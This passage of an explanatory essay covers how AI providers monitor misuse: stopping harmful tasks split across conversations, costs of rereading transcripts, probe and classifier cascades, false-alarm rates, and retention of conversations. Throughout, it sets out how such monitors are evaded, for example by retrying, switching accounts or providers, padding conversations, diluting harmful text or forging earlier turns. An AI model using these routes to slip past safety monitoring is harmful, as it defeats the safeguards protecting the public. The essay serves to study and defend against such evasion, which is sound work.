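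The cost falls on innocent users who need the same information. To stop a task, the service has to withhold at least one necessary part. Suppose that for every attacker, d harmless people ask for the least requested part, and nothing distinguishes them from the attacker. Refusing that part with probability q stops a single attempt with probability q and refuses qd harmless requests on average. If the service will accept B harmless refusals per attack, the lowest attack success rate it can achieve is

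1 − B/d, for B up to d.

With 20 harmless requests for each attack and one acceptable refusal, the attack still succeeds 95% of the time. If hardly anyone else needs one of the parts, d is small, and the service can defend against the attack by withholding that part while refusing few harmless requests.

Retrying makes divided tasks harder to block. If a service randomly refused half of all requests for each of six necessary parts, an attacker who tried once for each part would obtain all six only 1.6% of the time. With five attempts at each, the figure would be 83%. The attacker also learns which requests pass, but the service can't tell whether a refusal stopped an attack or inconvenienced a student.

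Sun and colleagues tested ten policies on 91 programming tasks, along with 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of functionality. They allowed each policy to refuse at most 1% of these requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or refused too many harmless requests. Attacks succeeded on the first attempt at least 99% of the time on kinds of task the defences had not encountered. The researchers made the test deliberately hard by generating harmless requests that closely matched the attackers' requests. The overlap between harmless and attackers' requests on a real service is unknown.

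According to the same paper, an ideal monitor that knew which accounts shared their answers could withhold only the last missing part, stopping every attack without refusing any harmless requests. Companies can approach this by linking accounts more reliably, making new accounts costly or controlling how people use the answers. Trusting long-standing accounts more than new ones also works against an attacker who gets only one attempt, but it treats every new user as suspect.

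In their 2025 paper, Brown and colleagues argue that changing accounts is already inconvenient, because attackers need new payment or verification details and may create unusual patterns. They suggest that AI companies could adopt identity checks like those of banks. But organised groups can still change accounts despite the inconvenience. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes commercial services that resell access to Claude. Some AI companies use these services to collect Claude's answers and train their own models. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed this traffic with unrelated requests and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them.

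An attacker can also use several companies' models, so that no single company has the full record. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports a case in which a platform for life-science researchers used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that hid the traffic, and shared its findings with other AI companies and the authorities, but the operator returned within days. Sharing findings after an investigation can expose a group's methods, but it doesn't let a monitor at one company connect a new request with one sent to another company the day before.

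### What companies do with linked accounts

Despite these limits, AI companies do find divided tasks by examining more than one conversation. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its coding agent against about thirty targets, dividing the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. According to Brown and colleagues, the company identified the campaign by connecting evidence from separate sessions.

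Anthropic describes similar cases from 2026. A group in Yemen developing missile guidance software split its work over multiple sessions so that no single session revealed its full intent. Safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests. In another case, a buyer in Russia used Claude to obtain goods, probably for government and defence customers. Anthropic calls the price enquiries, supplier searches and tender documents "individually mundane", but investigators could recognise their purpose from the whole record, which also included briefings about evading trade controls.

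Evidence from multiple conversations can also suggest that users are innocent. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group that was writing software for armed drones, but eight of them had done only ordinary freelance work. A search of 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A rule that treated every linked account or suspicious affiliation as proof of harm would have been wrong about most of that activity.

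This is one reason to have people review flags before an account loses access. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff then examine the surrounding conversation and patterns of behaviour over time. They may dismiss the flag, ask for a deeper review or ban the user and their other accounts. Banned users can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. It also bans groups of accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a cluster linked to Rybar, a Russian network that used ChatGPT to translate and write social media posts.

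Banning a person's other accounts depends on finding them. In June 2025, OpenAI banned an account belonging to the person who later carried out the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. DW reports that the attack came eight months after the ban and that OpenAI did not alert the police at the time of the ban. In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, disclosed that the shooter had also used a second account. The company's system for detecting repeat offenders had missed it, and OpenAI found it only after the shooter's name became public. The same failure to link accounts would let a divided task get past a monitor that keeps a separate record for each account, although this case did not involve decomposition, since the first account had drawn attention by itself.

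Published figures give only a vague idea of how often companies ban the wrong people. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About 11% of appeals succeeded, but the overturned bans were fewer than 0.4% of all bans. Neither figure is a false positive rate, because many wrongly banned users may never appeal and many banned accounts may belong to automated networks. The total also covers every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so outsiders trying to judge stateful monitoring would need separate figures for bans that depended on combining conversations, with an independent check of how many were justified.

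## What reading more context costs

Judging messages together has drawbacks besides wrongly banned accounts. A filter that reads more text needs more computing power and has more chances to raise a false alarm, and some of the extra text may come from an attacker trying to mislead it. If the filter compares separate conversations, the company also has to store them.

### Rereading the transcript

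Suppose a conversation has 20 turns of 300 tokens each. A filter that scores each turn once processes 6,000 tokens. A filter that rereads the whole transcript after every turn processes 300 tokens, then 600, then 900, and so on:

300 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 300 × 210 = 63,000 tokens.

Rereading the whole conversation at every turn multiplies the work by (n + 1)/2 for n turns. That is 10.5 times for 20 turns and about 50 times for 100.

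Caching removes most of the repetition. A language model can store and reuse its intermediate results for text it has already processed, so a filter that caches the transcript processes each of the 6,000 tokens only once. The model still compares every new token with all the earlier ones, but in a transcript this short those comparisons are a small part of the work. The stored results take up memory, and they are useful only while the earlier text stays the same. A filter that drops old turns or rewrites a summary after each message has to start again.

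Shortening the transcript also reduces computation. In *Defensive M2S*, Kim (2026) trained three guard models on conversations reduced to only the user's messages. Formatting those messages as a plain list cut the average test conversation from about 3,100 tokens to about 175. At that ratio, rereading the compressed transcript after each of 20 turns would take about 3,500 tokens, fewer than reading every full turn once.

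The effect on accuracy depended heavily on the format of the list. The table gives the share of attacks that each model caught:

| Guard model | Full conversation | Bulleted list | Numbered list | Laid out as Python code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |

Kim emphasises the 93.8%, but it is the best of nine combinations, and replacing the bullets with numbers cut it to 33.6%. A model that had learned to follow the conversations shouldn't depend so much on punctuation. Kim also gives no false positive rate for this test, so the 93.8% could partly reflect a model that flags almost everything. In a smaller test that included 93 harmless conversations, Llama Guard caught 98% of the attacks and wrongly flagged about 1% of the harmless conversations in list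 form, but it caught only a quarter of the attacks in the larger test. Leaving out the replies also hides whether the assistant refused or complied.

### Cascades and probes

A cascade saves money by running a cheap classifier on everything and an expensive one only on what the first flags. If the two cost c₁ and c₂ per exchange, and the first passes on a share e, the average cost is

c₁ + e·c₂.

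In Anthropic's two-stage system, the first classifier was about a third the size of the second and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. The cascade therefore used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the larger classifier on everything. A flag from the first stage only triggers a second check, so the first stage can flag many harmless exchanges without blocking anyone. But the second stage can't catch attacks that the first stage misses, because it never receives them. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their recorded attacks.

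This system cost 5.4 times less to run than Anthropic's first exchange classifier, which used the prompt as context when judging the response. Much of the saving came from newer models. The updated second-stage classifier alone cut the cost by a factor of three, and the cascade and other changes account for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

Linear probes reduce the cost much further. As a language model processes text, it represents each token by long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and turns the sum into a probability of harm:

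p = σ(w·a + b),

where a stands for the activations, w and b are learned, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The chatbot has to compute its activations anyway to write an answer, so the probe adds almost no work. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many. The activations for each token also depend on the earlier text, so the probe gets the context without rereading it.

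In Anthropic's final system, a probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's. The table gives costs relative to the older pair of input and output classifiers:

| System | Relative computing cost | Real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|
| First exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
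| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 43 times less compute than the first exchange classifier. It flagged 0.05% of production traffic during a month-long trial that began in December 2025. Some of those exchanges may have been harmful, so 0.05% isn't the false positive rate. The system may also flag scientists more often than average, because the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

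Long inputs are harder for probes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on short texts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They then hid such requests among source code in prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens:

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
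| Probe, highest-scoring tokens | 0% | 44.0% |
| Probe, highest average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Averaging token scores over the whole prompt hides a short harmful request. Taking the highest score avoids that, but then any harmless token can trigger the filter. Averaging over ten tokens at a time worked much better than either method. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

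The ten-token probe did worse on conversations. It missed 26% of attacks that escalated over several turns, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. The probe flagged 11% of harmless security conversations written to resemble such attacks, and Gemini flagged 20%, though judging from the percentages, there were probably only about 61 of these conversations. Passing the probe's uncertain cases to Gemini gave a lower overall error than using Gemini alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, but the margins of error were wide.

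### False alarms over a whole conversation

Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless turns and ends a conversation at the first flag. If its errors on different turns were independent, it would interrupt

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

of harmless 50-turn conversations. The figure would be 0.5% for five turns and 18% for 200.

In practice, a filter's errors cluster within conversations. A pharmacist may ask about doses all afternoon, and a novelist's villain may make threats in every chapter, so a filter that misjudges one of their messages will probably misjudge others. Rereading the transcript at each turn makes errors on neighbouring turns even more likely to occur together, because consecutive scores depend on mostly the same text. The error rate per turn therefore gives only a range for the share of conversations interrupted. At an error rate of 0.1% per turn, the filter interrupts as few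 as 0.1% of 50-turn conversations if it errs on every turn of the ones it interrupts, and 5% if no conversation contains more than one error.

An operator can measure the rate directly by running the filter on harmless conversations and recording the highest score in each. To interrupt no more than 1% of them, the operator sets the threshold near the 99th percentile of those scores. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) developed this procedure in *E-valuator* for models that score an AI agent's work step by step, but it applies to any sequence of scores. It doesn't assume that errors are independent, because the highest scores already reflect any clustering. A simpler method is to divide the allowed rate by the number of turns, which gives 0.02% per turn for 50 turns. This also keeps interruptions within the limit, but when errors cluster, the threshold is stricter than necessary and the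 filter misses more attacks.

By Sadhuka and colleagues' formula, an operator needs at least 299 harmless conversations to be 95% sure that a filter's false-positive rate is below 1%, and at least 2,995 to be equally sure that it is below 0.1%.

Sadhuka and colleagues also propose a way to combine the scores. Adapted to a safety filter, it compares how likely the scores so far would be in a harmful conversation and in a harmless one:

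Mₜ = P(scores up to turn t | harmful) / P(scores up to turn t | harmless).

If both of the filter's probabilities were exact, a harmless conversation would have at most a 1% chance of reaching M = 100, however long it lasted. Real filters only estimate these probabilities, so the researchers still set the threshold from recorded examples.

An operator may prefer to fix the share of attacks that the filter stops. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) does this with recorded attacks, each labelled with the turn at which it succeeds. It uses the least strict threshold that stops enough of these attacks in time. To stop 95% of future attacks using 60 recorded ones, the threshold has to stop 58 of the 60. The guarantee holds only if future attacks resemble the recorded ones. In tests on attack strategies missing from the recordings, the filter still met its target in most but not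 all cases. The method also doesn't limit false alarms, so a filter that stopped every conversation immediately would meet the target.

Whichever rate an operator fixes, the harmless test conversations have to resemble real ones. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested a detector based on gradients, which show how a model's parameters would have to change to make a given answer more likely. The detector calculates the gradient for an answer that starts with "Sure" and compares it with the gradients that harmful requests produce. When they set the threshold using machine-written harmless conversations, the detector flagged 9% of those conversations but 91% of 2,000 real ones from WildChat.

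Length probably explains part of that gap. Most of the machine-written conversations had two turns, many of the real ones were much longer, and the detector used the highest score from any three consecutive user messages. Some of the real conversations also contained attempted jailbreaks. Sheta and colleagues recommend thresholds that take length into account, because otherwise most false alarms affect people who have long conversations. But if the threshold rises with length, an attacker can get a more lenient threshold by padding the conversation.

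### When extra text misleads the filter

Users write about half of a chatbot conversation and can steer the rest. A program that sends requests to a model may also supply the whole history, including replies the model never wrote. Mishra and colleagues point out that systems typically trust earlier messages even when the user controls them. An invented thread could therefore get a harmful message past a filter, using context in the same way that the thread about a film title clears a harmless one.

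Extra text can change a filter's verdict even if nobody wrote it to deceive the filter. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guard models on 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with harmless Wikipedia passages attached. Many chatbots add documents to a question in this way, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts on average, and 72% of those changes were from correct to wrong. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, with 24% of its verdicts changing.

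The researchers also kept a chatbot's response fixed and added passages only to the request shown with it. The guard models changed their verdict on the response 8.4% of the time. The researchers checked a sample of 150 changes by hand and found that 64% made the verdict worse. Adding one passage worsened the verdicts nearly as much as adding ten, so the total length wasn't the main cause. Telling the guard models about the added context, or letting them reason for longer, helped only slightly.

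Length matters more when the filler is much longer than the harmful text. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guard models and settings on harmful passages placed inside harmless Wikipedia text. Average recall fell from 76% for inputs of about 250 words to 25% for inputs of about 32,000. When copies of the harmful passage filled the same space instead, recall fell only from 85% to 68%. About two-thirds of the first drop therefore seems to come from dilution by harmless text, and the rest from length itself. A few models failed to give a valid verdict on some of the longest inputs, and these failures counted as errors.

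Chen and colleagues measured this dilution inside six of the models. When reaching a verdict, the models gave the harmful passage a share of attention (the weight placed on each part of the input) that was three to five times smaller in the longest inputs than in the shortest. Removing the filler raised average recall from 48% to 70%. Keeping the same amount of random filler instead of the harmful passage lowered recall to 24%, so shortening the input helps only if the harmful part remains.

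Conversation history can also make a filter miss more attacks. Zhang and colleagues set the small version of Llama Guard 3 to halt 5% of harmless conversations, then compared how it judged responses with and without the earlier turns. On four sets of machine-generated attacks, including the history raised the share of attacks the model missed by 21 to 38 percentage points, in one case from 47.6% to 73.1%. On two sets based on human-written attacks, it made little difference.

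Sheta and colleagues found that the best amount of context depends on the model. With gradients from Llama 3.1, their detector had an AUROC of 0.81 when it scored user messages singly and 0.74 when it scored them all together. With Qwen2.5, scoring them together worked slightly better, but both AUROCs were poor, at 0.56 singly and 0.59 together.

The same detector did worse on attacks that deliberately build up a harmless-looking history. On 149 successful gradual escalations, its AUROC with Llama 3.1 was 0.50 for single messages and 0.31 for groups of three. With more context, it usually rated these attacks as safer than ordinary conversations. However, it read only the user's messages, and the harmful material usually appeared in the replies, so a filter that read both might have caught more.

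One defence is to score the latest message both alone and in context, and to flag it when

max{f(xₜ), f(x₁, …, xₜ)} ≥ τ.

Under this rule, the history can raise suspicion but never lower it. An attacker gains nothing from a reassuring introduction, but the film fan who writes "Keep the hell out" still gets flagged. To avoid flagging that person, the filter has to let some reassuring context lower suspicion. For high-risk requests, an operator could accept such context only from sources that users can't edit, such as the system prompt or a verified account.

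Chen and colleagues address dilution by splitting a long input into pieces that the guard model reads separately. This improved the average result of six guard models by 22%, but each piece is another chance for a false alarm.

### Keeping conversations for later comparison

A monitor that looks for harmful tasks split across conversations needs a record of those conversations. In June 2026, Anthropic made keeping such a record a condition of using its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Its terms require it to keep prompts and answers for at least 30 days and then delete them, unless a safety investigation or the law requires longer. Anthropic's reason, as quoted in the security company JetStream's guide *AI Advisory*, is that safeguards for these models must work "over a retained window of usage data rather than on a single request".

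A monitor with a 30-day record can connect requests sent up to 30 days apart. Someone who waited longer between the parts of a harmful task could escape detection, unless an earlier part had already led to an investigation.

Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers. The provider therefore can't compare the text of separate conversations later, but it can still filter each request as it arrives. Chat programs usually send the conversation so far with every request, so the filter can detect escalation within one conversation.

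Anthropic's zero-retention agreements cover its API and products that use a company's API key, such as Claude Code, but not its other products unless the contract says so. Some features are exceptions. Anthropic keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them, and it may also retain data for prompt caching, so a customer may have to choose between cheaper processing and stricter privacy.

Customers with these agreements had to turn retention on to use the new models. According to Anthropic's instructions, they could turn it on in selected workspaces and keep zero retention in the others. Many companies objected, and Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Anthropic dropped the requirement after businesses said it made the models difficult to use with sensitive information.

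The replacement is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026. It combines automated monitoring with the option to store the monitoring data in a cloud the customer controls. A monitor could then still connect conversations within one company. Detecting an attack spread across several companies' accounts would be harder and would depend on what the monitor could send out of each customer's cloud.

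A provider could also store less about each conversation. A list of risk scores reveals little about a user, but a filter can't use it to tell the chemistry student from an attacker with the same scores. A short written summary, like the safety notes that ChatGPT uses, preserves more of the meaning. But if the summary is wrong, the mistake can carry over into the user's later conversations.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also limits storage. Companies may process only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and may keep it only as long as that purpose requires. The regulation sets no general limit in days, so a company has to justify the period it chooses, and data kept indefinitely is harder to justify than data kept for 30 days.

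Private messages between people have further protection in the EU, where the ePrivacy Directive generally prohibits anyone else from monitoring them without the users' consent or specific legal authority. In 2021 the EU passed a temporary exemption that let messaging services voluntarily scan for child sexual abuse material. If messages are end-to-end encrypted, the service can't read them on its servers and would have to run any filter on users' devices.
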